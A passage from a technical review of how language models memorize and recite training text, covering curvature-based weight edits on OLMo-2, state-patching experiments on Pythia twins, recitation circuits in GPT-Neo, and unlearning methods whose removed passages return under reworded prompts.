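| 2, 1 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 100% | 3 | 4.5 |

With a threshold of 60%, the rule keeps only the first pair and deletes the other three, so a matrix can keep most of its curvature and lose most of its components. With a threshold of 95%, the rule keeps the first three pairs and deletes the last, although deleting the third would do only a ninth as much harm, because the ranking doesn't depend on the coefficients. A direction is flat if a small change along it has little effect, but deleting a large coefficient is a large change, so the edit can harm general prediction even when it removes only flat directions.

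### What happens to recitation

Each MLP in OLMo-2 has three weight matrices, two that expand the state and one that compresses it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Merullo and colleagues edited six of the 96 MLP matrices, the two expanding ones in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature in each matrix.

They measured exact recitation on web passages from the training data, with a 64-token prefix and a 48-token continuation, and on 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They also measured perplexity on a sample of the Pile. For comparison, they ran BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of passages to learn which MLP weights to switch off, and a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no text and ranks directions by how strongly the weight matrix amplifies them.

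| Model | Edit | Web passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| OLMo-2 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

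The quotations are the most important comparison, because neither method had used them. BalancedSubnet had trained on half of the web passages and suppressed the other half almost as well as the curvature edit did, but the 7B model still recited 60.0% of the quotations after BalancedSubnet, compared with 16.1% after the curvature edit. The curvature edit suppresses recitation broadly, while BalancedSubnet mostly suppresses text like the examples it trained on. Perplexity is also lower after the curvature edit than after BalancedSubnet in the 7B model, but higher in the 1B model.

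Counts of exact matches overstate the damage to recall, as in other removal studies. If errors were spread evenly, a model could get 80% of tokens right and still reproduce only 16% of the eight-token quotations exactly. But the curvature edit also reduced recitation on a measure that tolerates small errors. Only 8.8% of the web passages were at least 75% correct, and on average about 70% of the tokens in a continuation would have to change to restore the original. Some of that distance may arise because the model leaves the passage after one wrong token and continues with its own text.

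It is unclear whether curvature matters at all. In the 7B model, the SVD edit did nearly as well as the curvature edit on quotations and slightly better on the other two measures, though it used no data and changed only one layer. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix may most strongly amplify the input patterns that typical text produces, so rankings by curvature and by singular value would largely agree. Curvature had a clear advantage only on quotations in the 1B model.

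Alternatively, any damage to late MLPs might break long exact recitation first. BalancedSubnet provides some evidence against this, since it raised the 7B model's perplexity about as much as the curvature edit did but left most quotations intact. However, the two edits damage the model differently. On many memorized prefixes, the model just repeated the word "measure" after BalancedSubnet, while it usually wrote plausible text after the curvature edit. Deleting random pairs of patterns until perplexity rose by the same amount would be a better control.

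The edited model can still recite very well-known text. Given the opening of the preamble to the US Constitution, it continued correctly with "establish Justice, insure domestic Tranquility". Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter novel, it inserted "London" after "Privet Drive" and then rejoined the original sentence. Both texts are so common that the directions they use may count as general ones, but these are only two examples.

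Merullo and colleagues also varied where the prompt began and ended, as Huang and colleagues had done in their test of unlearning methods. After the curvature edit, the average exact match length was 6.6 tokens with the original prompts and 13.3 with the best of the varied prompts. For BalancedSubnet, it rose from 4.6 to 9.8. Merullo and colleagues consider both methods more robust than earlier ones, for which varying the prompts recovered 13 to 16 extra tokens. But the earlier results come from a much smaller model, GPT-Neo 125M, and the curvature edit did no better in proportion, since the recovered text doubled in length. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories completely, and they expect some to return after further training.

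### What else the model loses

The edit harmed some abilities far more than others. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited 7B model with the original on several families of tests and reported how much of the original score it kept:

- Logical reasoning without arithmetic: 95% to 106%.
- Questions whose answer is in a supplied text: 93% to 99%.
- Factual questions answered from memory: 74% to 86%.
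- Arithmetic and mathematical word problems: 66% to 74%.

The edited model kept 3% to 16% of its recitation. BalancedSubnet shows a different pattern of losses, as the individual scores show.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
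| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |

BalancedSubnet kept nearly all the facts and most of the arithmetic, but it lost more elsewhere, including almost all of the model's small ability to sort words alphabetically and 18 points on a test of adjective order. On the 27 tasks in the BigBench-Hard reasoning benchmark, the average loss was 2.4 points for the curvature edit and 3.6 for BalancedSubnet. The choice between them therefore depends on what a developer needs to protect. The curvature edit removes more memorized text that nobody listed for removal, but it also removes more facts.

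The arithmetic failures are quite specific. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model had to add the sheep in three cities. It wrote the same steps as the original model, including the correct final sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized sums, or that it may calculate with precise structures that few other inputs use.

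The apparent gains in logic are weaker evidence. The rise on Boolean expressions amounts to twelve more correct answers out of 250, and chance could explain much of it. The paper also presents one example as improved reasoning even though the edited model reached the right answer despite two mistakes. It split the expression "False or not (True) and False" in the wrong place, then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The model's logical ability seems to have survived the edit, but there is little reason to think that it improved.

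Merullo and colleagues tested the 7B model on factual relations such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer. Accuracy changed by only a few points for the relations that models see most often, but for the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, it fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. But the pattern is what dilution predicts, because a fact that many texts mention adds to the average curvature repeatedly, while a rare one adds very little.

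### Separation by how widely a direction is used

These results don't fit neatly with either explanation of recall. The edit cut recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% and left reasoning nearly intact, so recall can't share all its weights with general ability. But these directions also serve factual knowledge and arithmetic, whereas a dedicated component should do little besides recall. Goodfire's summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, describes a method "to identify and suppress memorized content". The edit does suppress that content, but it identifies weight directions that typical text rarely needs, and recitation is only one of their uses.

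The raw activations also seem to differ in degree, with both kinds of text using both flat and sharp directions. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did. Removing the flat directions stops exact recitation partly because recitation relies on them more, and partly because it tolerates so little error.

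The separation was cleaner in a model where the memorized content was useless by design. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters and gave 10% of the training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. Editing the model reduced the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. None of the classifier's other abilities depended on the random labels, whereas the rarely used directions in a language model also hold much that people want to keep.

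Later work suggests that directions of this kind are spare capacity more than a store of recited text. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, change a model only along directions that are flat on a sample of general text, so that its general behaviour stays nearly the same. They report that models changed this way can unlearn chosen material on two standard unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, and keep most of what a model retrained without that material would know. They also train models within flat directions to solve mathematical problems and write code, and the models learn competitively. If new skills fit in flat directions as well as recited passages do, flatness alone doesn't identify memorized text.

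The two papers may seem to disagree about whether it is safe to change flat directions, since the curvature edit cost OLMo-2 a fifth of its knowledge on some tests. The size of the change probably explains the difference. Xiao and colleagues bound the disturbance to general behaviour by

$$\tfrac12\sum_{l}\kappa_l\,\|\Delta W_l\|^2,$$

where $\kappa_l$ is the largest curvature that the restriction allows in matrix *l* and $\|\Delta W_l\|$ is the size of the change to it. Flatness lowers the first factor, but a large enough change still does damage. Their training starts with no change and adds to it gradually, while the edit by Merullo and colleagues deletes every component below the threshold at once. The bound also covers only the text in the sample. Rare facts may be missing from it, just as memorized passages are.

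The edit also depends on knowing some memorized text in advance. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by trying many combinations and measuring recitation on about 500 known passages. They acknowledge this in a footnote and hope that a better understanding will make it unnecessary. They emphasize that the edit needs no list of passages to forget, but this is true only of the curvature calculation. A developer who had no memorized passages to test on could still edit a fixed set of layers, but couldn't tell whether it was the right set.

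### Late layers here, low layers in small models

Layers 23 to 25 are about three-quarters of the way up OLMo-2 7B. But most of the evidence from small models, including the two low-layer heads and the idiom experiment, points to the lowest layers. Huang and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they had trained on certain passages. The copies' computations differed most in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, out of 12 layers.

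Part of the conflict may come from how researchers choose layers. Merullo and colleagues looked for layers where an edit would stop recitation without raising perplexity much. Early layers process all text, so this search would tend to reject them even if recall depended heavily on them. Similarly, Menta and colleagues bypassed attention layer by layer and could reduce recitation while keeping text coherent only in the last quarter of the network. Late layers may be where recall can be interrupted with the least damage to other text, whether or not the model stores the memorized text there.

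This can be consistent with the idiom results, in which removing MLP output in the upper layers of GPT-2 medium rarely changed the recalled word. The late MLPs can have little effect on any one word and still be decisive for a long recitation, because an idiom requires one correct word and a web passage requires 48 correct tokens. An intervention that changed only 7% of tokens would leave 93% of idioms intact but only about 3% of the 48-token continuations.

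Model size may also be a factor, as it was for the low-layer head that mattered only in Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. But size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the image classifier is smaller than any of the language models that Merullo and colleagues edited, and its best layers were the first and last of 12, which worked better together than either alone.

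## How much of a recited passage is ordinary prediction

A model would predict some tokens in a recited passage correctly even if it had never seen the passage, such as "time" after "You can unsubscribe at any" in the newsletter form. Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on how recitation combines these tokens with ones that have to come from memory. In the first, they overwrote parts of a model's internal state while it recited and recorded which tokens stayed the same. In the second, they copied internal states from a model that had been trained on a passage into a matching model that had not.

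### One prompt followed through

Both experiments use interchange interventions. One of the paper's examples is the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, which is in the Pile. Suppose the prefix begins "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive" and the model has continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very". The next memorized token is "much", and a researcher wants to know whether the model's prediction of it depends on the name "Dursley".

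1. The researcher runs the model on a random text from the Pile and saves the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. The researcher runs the model on the Harry Potter text and overwrites one state, for example the one at "Dursley" after layer 4, with the saved state from the same position and layer of the random text.
3. The higher layers compute as usual. Any later position that looks back at "Dursley" now finds a state that belongs to a different text.
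4. The researcher checks whether the model's top choice is still "much".

If "much" survives, the prediction did not need that state at that point in the computation.

The effect of overwriting a state depends as much on the layer as on the word. Overwriting a state at the bottom of the network is close to replacing the word itself, which Stoehr and colleagues did with GPT-Neo. Overwriting it higher up leaves intact whatever the lower layers have already copied to other positions. If a replacement breaks the prediction after layer 4 but not after layer 8, layers 5 to 8 must have copied the information to other positions.

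Huang and colleagues did this for every prefix position and every layer, and condensed the results into a dependency score for each memorized token. Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location *l* (one position at one layer) after which the model still produces the memorized token. The score for the token at step *t* of the continuation is then

$$d_t = 1-\min_{l}\,p_l .$$

If a token stays the same under 100%, 95% and 20% of the replacements at three locations, its score is 0.8. A score near zero means no single replacement in the prefix changes the token.

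The paper prints a maximum where this formula has a minimum, which is probably a mistake. Nearly every token stays the same after a replacement at some irrelevant location, so a maximum would push almost all scores to zero. The paper also states that the first token after the prefix always scores 1, because the model computes that token directly from the final state at the last prefix position, and only the minimum gives that result.

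### What the memorized tokens depend on

The main test used 50 inserted passages, some of them shuffled, that a copy of Pythia-160M had memorized. (The paper gives their frequency as one in ten million examples, but this is presumably a mistake for one in ten thousand, since the training data for these runs held only about two million examples.) A second test, on 50 passages from the Pile that Pythia 6.9B recites, showed the same pattern.

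Some memorized tokens did not depend on the prefix, and their share grew as the continuation went on. Many of the dependencies were grammatical, such as an object depending on its verb or a closing parenthesis on the opening one. In text without a clear structure, tokens depended on more positions in the prefix, and these positions tended to hold rare words, the kind that head L1H2 in GPT-Neo attends to.

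Tokens that did depend on the prefix mostly depended on states from the middle of the network. After layer 4 of 12, replacing the state still mattered at one location on average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cue for a memorized token is an abstract state more than a particular word, and that no single state encodes the whole continuation. They suggest that the model stores information about some of the tokens and produces the rest by ordinary prediction.

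Tests with altered prompts partly support the idea of an abstract cue. Pythia 6.9B still finished the Harry Potter sentence as in the book when the couple became "The Dursley family", when they moved to "Oak Street", and even when they became "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one". But for "Mr and Mrs Kingsley" the model wrote that they were "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy". Changing "proud to say" to "glad to say" also broke the recitation, but changing it to "delighted to assert" and slightly altering the address did not. Replacements with a related meaning preserved the recitation more often than random ones. But if the cue were simply the meaning of the sentence, "glad" should have worked at least as well as "Slytherin".

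The dependency scores are weaker evidence for gap-filling than they look, because the interventions do not change the tokens the model has already generated. By the twentieth token of the continuation, the context contains nineteen tokens of memorized text. If the model had stored the passage as a chain in which every few tokens cue the next, dependence on the prefix would fade with each step, as it did in the experiment, even though every token came from memory.

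Dentan and colleagues found short-range attention for recalled passages and interpret it as the gap-filling that Huang and colleagues describe, but a chain of stored tokens would produce the same pattern. Dentan and colleagues also conclude that the abilities involved differ from the model's general-purpose ones. If that is right, the gap-filling is not quite ordinary prediction either. Replacing states in the generated text as well as in the prefix would help distinguish gap-filling from a chain of stored tokens.

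Replacing one state at a time also misses redundancy. If "Dursley" and "Privet" can each identify the novel, then replacing either one changes nothing, and "much" gets a low score even if the model needs one of the two. Scores can also be too high, because a state from a random text may disturb the computation just by being out of place. The paper does not test the same replacements on text that the model predicts equally well without having memorized it, which would show how large that disturbance is.

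### Tokens that a model without the passage also predicts

The injection method gives a more direct count because its control model trained on the same data without the inserted passages. Huang and colleagues took about 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the 160M model had memorized, and the control model correctly predicted about 25% of those tokens.

That figure is an average over 120 passages, some of which are shuffled, making the next token close to unpredictable. The paper does not give the proportion of shuffled text. If a third of the tokens came from shuffled passages and the control model got none of those right, it must have predicted 37.5% of the others correctly.

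Counting correct predictions also understates how much general skill contributes. A token that the control model ranks second, with a probability of 30%, counts as fully memorized. Yet specifying it takes only about 1.7 bits, compared with about 13 for a token with a probability of one in ten thousand. Memorizing the likelier token requires only a small change in the model's prediction.

A model that predicts a quarter of the tokens correctly cannot recite a passage. If its correct predictions were independent, it would get ten in a row less than once in a million attempts.

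Larger models are better at predicting unseen text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on comparable unseen passages. With greedy decoding, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. At that length, ordinary prediction accounts for about 24% of what looks like recall. This is close to the 25% for Pythia only by coincidence, because the Pythia figure counts single tokens and this one counts runs of ten.

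Ordinary prediction explains far less of longer runs. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 50-token stretches of books. They treat a stretch as memorized only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which they set from the probabilities the model gives to a matched document outside its training data. The thresholds range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or a geometric average of 29% to 38% per token. A model can therefore give each correct token a fairly high probability through general skill alone and still have almost no chance of producing the whole stretch.

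Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, arrive at a much larger share for ordinary prediction by comparing prompts instead of texts. They ask whether a continuation *s* is likely only after its own prefix *p*, or also after unrelated prefixes $q_1,\dots,q_c$ drawn at random from the training data. Their measure is

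$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}P(s\mid q_i)} .$$

In their example, a model may well write "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by", but the ratio stays low because the name is a common placeholder that is also fairly likely after many other prefixes. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition had too low a ratio, as did around 40% of a public set of sequences that each occur only once in the training data.

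These percentages probably overstate the role of general skill. The test identifies continuations that do not depend on their prefix, but a model may have memorized some of those word for word. A much-repeated licence, for instance, could be more likely than other text after almost any prefix. The validation experiment has the same limitation. Tiwari and colleagues retrained small models without a given pair of prefix and continuation, but deliberately left other occurrences of the continuation in the data, so the retrained model could still learn it from those.

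### Moving states between twin models

The control model failed to predict about three-quarters of the memorized tokens, but it might still have most of the machinery needed to produce them and lack only some crucial input. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave both models the same prefix, copied internal states from the treatment model (the one that had memorized the passage) into the control model, and let the control model's remaining layers finish the computation. If the control model then produces the memorized token, its remaining layers can turn the treatment model's state into that token.

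Using the same prompt on both sides avoids the main weakness of the random-text replacements, because the imported state at least comes from the right text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of contradictory facts, uses this design for a similar reason, after replacement states from other prompts proved unstable.

To find out what a single MLP contributes, the researchers built three versions of the control model's state after that MLP's layer. All three contain the treatment model's residual stream from the layers below and its attention output at that layer, and they differ only in how the MLP's output is produced.

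| Version | Weights of the MLP | Input to the MLP | Share of cases with the memorized token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Control model | Control model | $p_{\text{none}}$ |
| In | Control model | Treatment model | $p_{\text{in}}$ |
| Out | Treatment model | Treatment model | $p_{\text{out}}$ |

The ratio *R* compares the gain from the second version with the gain from the third:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}} .$$

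*R* is the share of the MLP's effect on the memorized token that an MLP never trained on the passage can reproduce from the same input. Suppose the control model produces the memorized token in 10% of cases with the first version, 28% with the second and 40% with the third. The MLP's full effect is then 30 points, of which the control model's weights recover 18, so *R* is 60%. The ratio is unreliable where a layer has little effect. For example, rates of 10%, 11% and 12% would give an *R* of 50% from a difference of only one case in a hundred. The test for attention works the same way.

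The researchers left out the 25% of tokens that the control model predicts unaided. For the rest, *R* was above 50% in most attention and MLP layers, but about 30% in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4. As a check on the method, they also copied the state after the last layer, so the control model only had to convert that state into a token. This produced the memorized token in 85% of cases.

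Some interventions made the control model produce the first one or two memorized tokens, but the success rate was effectively zero by four tokens. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the memorized information is spread across tokens.

A rough calculation for the last layer gives about the same result. No later position can read a last-layer state, so the copied states can affect only the first new token, and the control model must predict the rest itself. With an 85% chance on the first token and 25% on each of the others, it would reproduce the first two tokens in about 21% of cases and the first four in about 1%. States copied at lower layers can influence later tokens, but they did not prevent the collapse either. The treatment model's weights evidently have to act again at each new position, so a cue from the prefix is not enough for a general-purpose model to rebuild the passage.

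### Why the twins agree so often

Huang and colleagues infer from the high values of *R* that memorization relies on computations learned from general text. The main problem with this inference is that the twins are nearly the same model. They share 80,000 steps of training and then read almost identical data, with the inserted passages making up less than 0.04%. Their MLPs would respond alike to almost any input, whether or not it involved memorization. The paper does not report *R* for unmemorized tokens or for some other difference between the twins, so it is hard to say how much sharing a value of 50% represents. If recall used only general machinery, *R* should be close to 100%. Many layers lost a substantial part of their effect because of this small difference in training data, which suggests that passage-specific weight changes contribute a good deal to recall.

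The upper layers also receive an input that the treatment model's lower layers have already shaped. If those lower layers retrieve the next word and the upper ones only strengthen it, the control model's upper layers could do the same job, and *R* would be low in the lower layers and high in the upper ones. The experiment found roughly this pattern. General layers would then be necessary for recall without storing any of the memorized text. Similarly, *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that small models that have memorized a few false sums still compute the correct answer on the way to the memorized wrong one.

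The four components with an *R* near 30%, such as L1H2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M, are also in the low layers, where most of the evidence from small models places recall. Huang and colleagues write that these components probably store memorized information, but that even there the control model recovers about 30% of the effect for a single token, so the memory is hard to isolate. The experiment therefore supports the view that recall is partly localized and that much of the machinery around it is shared.

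*R* may also depend on when in training the twins separate. At step 80,000 the general machinery is mature, and a new passage can use it. But Eichin and colleagues report that a large fraction of memorization in Pythia happens very early, before basic generalization has appeared. A passage learned by step 1,000 has much less to build on, so the step-80,000 value of *R* may not apply to it. Twins that separate at step 1,000 could test this.

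Copying states between models can also create effects that neither model has. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example from Apertus, an open language model. The base model scored 0.43 on the paper's measure and a fine-tuned version scored −0.04. Copying states from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, a drop almost twice as large as the gap between the two models. The Pythia twins differ much less than a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the distortion is probably smaller for them. But the last-layer check failed in 15% of cases, so there is some mismatch even between the twins.

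*Weight Patching* (2026) uses state swaps between models as supporting evidence, but its main test swaps the weights themselves. The step from the "in" version to the "out" version is already similar, because it changes one MLP's weights while keeping its input fixed. A weight swap could also be tested beyond the first new token. If the control model could recite 20 or 30 tokens after receiving the treatment model's weights for the MLPs of layers 1 and 3, that would be much stronger evidence than an *R* of 30% that the memorization is located in the lower layers.

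### Starting a passage and continuing it

If memory supplies only some of the tokens, there should be points in a recitation where the model could either continue the training text or diverge from it. Lasy and colleagues constructed such points for GPT-Neo 125M by shortening memorized prefixes. One prefix came from a biography of an Olympic athlete, which continues with the reference list and the category "1907 births". Given the shortened prefix, the model instead wrote that the man "was born in Berlin, Germany" and continued with a made-up biography.

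From these points they built pairs of texts for two tasks, each with its own circuit. Each pair for starting a recitation combines a shortened memorized text with a similar text that the model has not memorized. In one pair, the memorized text describes a man as a South Korean fencer. The next token in the training text is a full stop, but the model predicts "who". The other text describes a different man as a South Korean sprinter, and there the model predicts a full stop. The circuit for starting a recitation consists of the connections through which activations from the sprinter text make the model predict a full stop in the fencer text.

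The two texts in each pair for continuing a recitation differ only in their last token. In one pair, both texts say that a man is a Polish weightlifter. The first ends with the memorized full stop, and the model continues with "He". The second ends with the model's own choice, "who", and the model continues with "competed". In another pair, one text ends with "field" after "Pakistani", and the model continues with "hockey", while the other ends with "politician".

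These examples suggest why the continuing circuit needs only 14 connections. Almost any model would write "hockey" after "Pakistani field". The two texts in a pair differ only in their last token, so the circuit may do little more than carry that token's identity to the output. Lasy and colleagues were also sceptical of such a small circuit, and suggest it may be one critical component of a larger mechanism.

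The starting circuit has a related problem. The sprinter's biography is not memorized, so the model predicts a full stop there for ordinary reasons. Copying activations from that biography into the run on the fencer's text makes a full stop more likely, which happens to be the memorized token there. The circuit may therefore control whether the model ends a sentence or adds a clause, and the model resumes the memorized text once the full stop is in place.

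The circuit's size also depends on the measure. It took 141 connections to reproduce the shift in the gap between the two candidates' scores, but at least 1,923, or about 6% of the model, to reproduce the rise in the memorized token's own score. The researchers set aside circuits that large as too noisy to verify.

Their transfer tests show that the starting circuit also works on the continuation task, where it can stop most continuations and partly restore them. When the model had left the memorized text, copying in activations from the memorized branch through its 141 connections made the memorized token the top choice in 69% of cases, up from 13%. A larger starting circuit of 332 connections raised this to 88%.

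The 14-connection circuit did poorly in the other direction. It closed about 41% of the gap that a full replacement closes on the starting task, but only because the competing token's score fell more than the memorized token's. The memorized token's score should have risen from 11.66 to 13.74, but it fell to 8.68. This circuit can shift the choice between two tokens, but it does not start a recitation.

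Lasy and colleagues also tested both circuits on other parts of the Pile, using only the continuing task to limit computation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the memorized token was the model's top choice. The blocking columns show results with activations imported from the branch that left the training text, and the restoring columns show the reverse.

| Text | On the memorized branch | Blocking, 14 connections | Blocking, 141 connections | On the other branch | Restoring, 14 connections | Restoring, 141 connections |
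|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 77.6 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Company emails | 86.4 | 20.5 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 51.5 |
| Web pages | 90.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 23.8 | 47.4 |

Blocking recitation carries over to every kind of text, while restoring it works only about half the time with the larger circuit and hardly at all on emails with the smaller one. Lasy and colleagues suggest that different kinds of text trigger recitation through different mechanisms. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, since thousands of wrong tokens count as a successful block but only one token counts as a successful restoration. An intervention that merely disturbs the model will therefore look good at blocking.

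The choice of text limits what we can learn about recall from these circuits. Most of the pairs printed in the paper are one-line biographies of athletes, which follow a fixed pattern with a different name, country and sport each time. The hand-classified examples from Pythia 6.9B showed that a model can often complete such templates without having memorized them. Lasy and colleagues did not have a version of GPT-Neo 125M trained without these biographies, so they could not tell which tokens in their pairs the model had memorized and which it would have predicted anyway.

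## Removing memorized text from a trained model

Lasy and colleagues blocked recitation by swapping activations while GPT-Neo 125M was running, which left its weights unchanged. Removing a passage permanently requires changing the weights, and attempting this also tests the two explanations of recall. If recall uses dedicated components, it should be possible to remove the passage without damaging the model's other abilities, but not if recall is entangled with them.

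### Raising the loss on one passage

Gradient ascent is the simplest method of unlearning. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the memorized passage, whereas ordinary training lowers it, so the model gives the passage's tokens lower and lower probabilities.

The weaknesses of gradient ascent come from how the gradient depends on *p*, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent pushes down that token's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. A memorized token starts with *p* close to 1, so at first there is almost no push. Once the model has forgotten the token, the push stays near full strength, and the loss can keep rising without limit. Klochkov (2025) warns in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* that this can make the model collapse. Klochkov instead minimizes −log(1 − *p*), which pushes with a strength of *p*, so the push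 fades as the model forgets.

| Probability of the correct token | Push under gradient ascent | Push under Klochkov's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Optimizers such as Adam, a close relative of AdamW, get around the slow start because they rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size. They don't limit the damage, so most methods add a term that ties the model to its old behaviour on other text. Stoehr and colleagues did this with the contrastive objective whose gradients had pointed to head L1H2. It combines a higher loss on one memorized passage with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on non-memorized ones. The procedure for sparse fine-tuning has four steps:

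1. Compute the gradient of the objective for every weight except the embeddings, the output matrix and the bias terms.
2. Keep the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients. In GPT-Neo 125M that is about 85,000 weights.
3. Take ten steps with Adam, changing only those weights.
4. Let the model continue the memorized prefix and count how many of the 50 tokens still match. For the non-memorized passages, count how many tokens still match what the model itself wrote before the edit.

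For comparison, Stoehr and colleagues also tuned all the weights and, separately, a random 0.1% of them. Tuning the high-gradient weights reduced recitation the most and disturbed the other passages the least. Tuning the random weights did not work.

The failure of the random weights says less about storage than it seems to. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the same distance $\eta$, however large or small its gradient is. For a set *S* of weights with gradients $g_i$, the loss on the memorized passage therefore rises by about

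$$\Delta L\approx\eta\sum_{i\in S}|g_i| .$$

Among all sets of 85,000 weights, the ones with the largest gradients give the largest sum, so a random set had to do worse no matter where the model stores the passage. The formula would also favour tuning all the weights, because that gives an even larger sum. It is therefore more surprising that sparse tuning did at least as well. The penalty may explain this. Changing 85 million weights disturbs the model's predictions on other text more than changing 85,000 does, and from the second step on, the penalty counteracts that disturbance and probably the unlearning too.

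Stoehr and colleagues also tried to overwrite passages, not just suppress them. They trained the model to respond to the original prompt with the continuation it had written when one word of the prompt was changed. Again, tuning the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients worked about as well as tuning all of them. Overwriting was harder than unlearning, as we'd expect if many different changes to the weights can disrupt a recitation but few can produce one particular alternative. The researchers also found it difficult to remove some memorized passages while leaving the others unchanged.

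### Prompts that bring the text back

Huang and colleagues repeated this kind of unlearning on GPT-Neo 125M and then changed the prompts. They compared gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning and neuron pruning. The pruning method, from the localization study by Chang and colleagues, learns which neurons to switch off. They pruned 0.1% of the neurons, or about 37.

For each 50-token prompt, they generated about 1,000 variants of two kinds. About 50 are position variants, which either extend the prompt by up to 20 tokens of the continuation or drop tokens from its start, leaving at least 21. The rest are rewordings, which replace one word or string of digits with one of about ten substitutes suggested by ChatGPT. The table shows the average exact match length out of 50, using the best variant of each kind for each passage.

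| Method | Original prompt | Best position variant | Best rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of fully recited passages rose from 22% to 56%. Even with the original prompts, their results varied widely between passages, with standard deviations of 18 and 20 tokens. If the model recited 22% of passages in full, it must have averaged only about 13 correct tokens on the others.

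The position variants need some caution because many of them include part of the continuation. A model that can no longer start reciting a passage may still be able to continue it after reading 20 correct tokens. The rewordings contain none of the continuation, and they recovered nearly as much.

In one example, a block of data contains the label "uncleHash" followed by a long string of letters and digits. After gradient ascent, the model got the first token of the continuation wrong, so its exact match length was zero, but its answer still included 21 consecutive characters of the correct string. When Huang and colleagues dropped the first few tokens of the prompt, the model produced the entire string correctly. A model can't infer such a string from general knowledge of language, so the unlearned weights must still have contained it.

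Another example is a notice from the California courts that begins "NOT TO BE PUBLISHED IN OFFICIAL REPORTS". With this prompt, the unlearned model made an error partway through a rule number, writing "coli", and continued with invented legal prose. When the prompt began "stay PUBLISHED" instead, the same model recited the notice to the end.

"Stay" is not a synonym for "not to be", so the recovery can't depend on preserving the meaning. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to how recall works, since many different prompts can produce the internal states that trigger it. A simpler explanation, at least in part, is that the unlearning was too narrow. It used one exact prompt for each passage, for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so no weight moved by much more than 0.0001. Such a small change could stop the model from reciting the passage on that prompt but have much less effect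 on slightly different ones. Unlearning each passage with hundreds of varied prompts would show how much of the recovery is due to narrow training.

Neuron pruning held up best, with only 14 tokens recovered, but the pruned model often repeated itself on the altered prompts. It may also have retained much of the memorized text despite its low scores. Huang and colleagues report that pruning lowered "self-accuracy" by 0.248 and "neg-accuracy" by 0.094. If self-accuracy is the share of a targeted passage's tokens that the model predicts correctly, the pruned model still got about three-quarters of them right. At 75% accuracy per token, with errors spread evenly, exact matches would average about 3 tokens, close to the measured 4. Neg-accuracy seems to cover passages that pruning should have left alone, so its fall suggests that some of the 37 neurons also help predict other text.

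### Learning which weights to switch off

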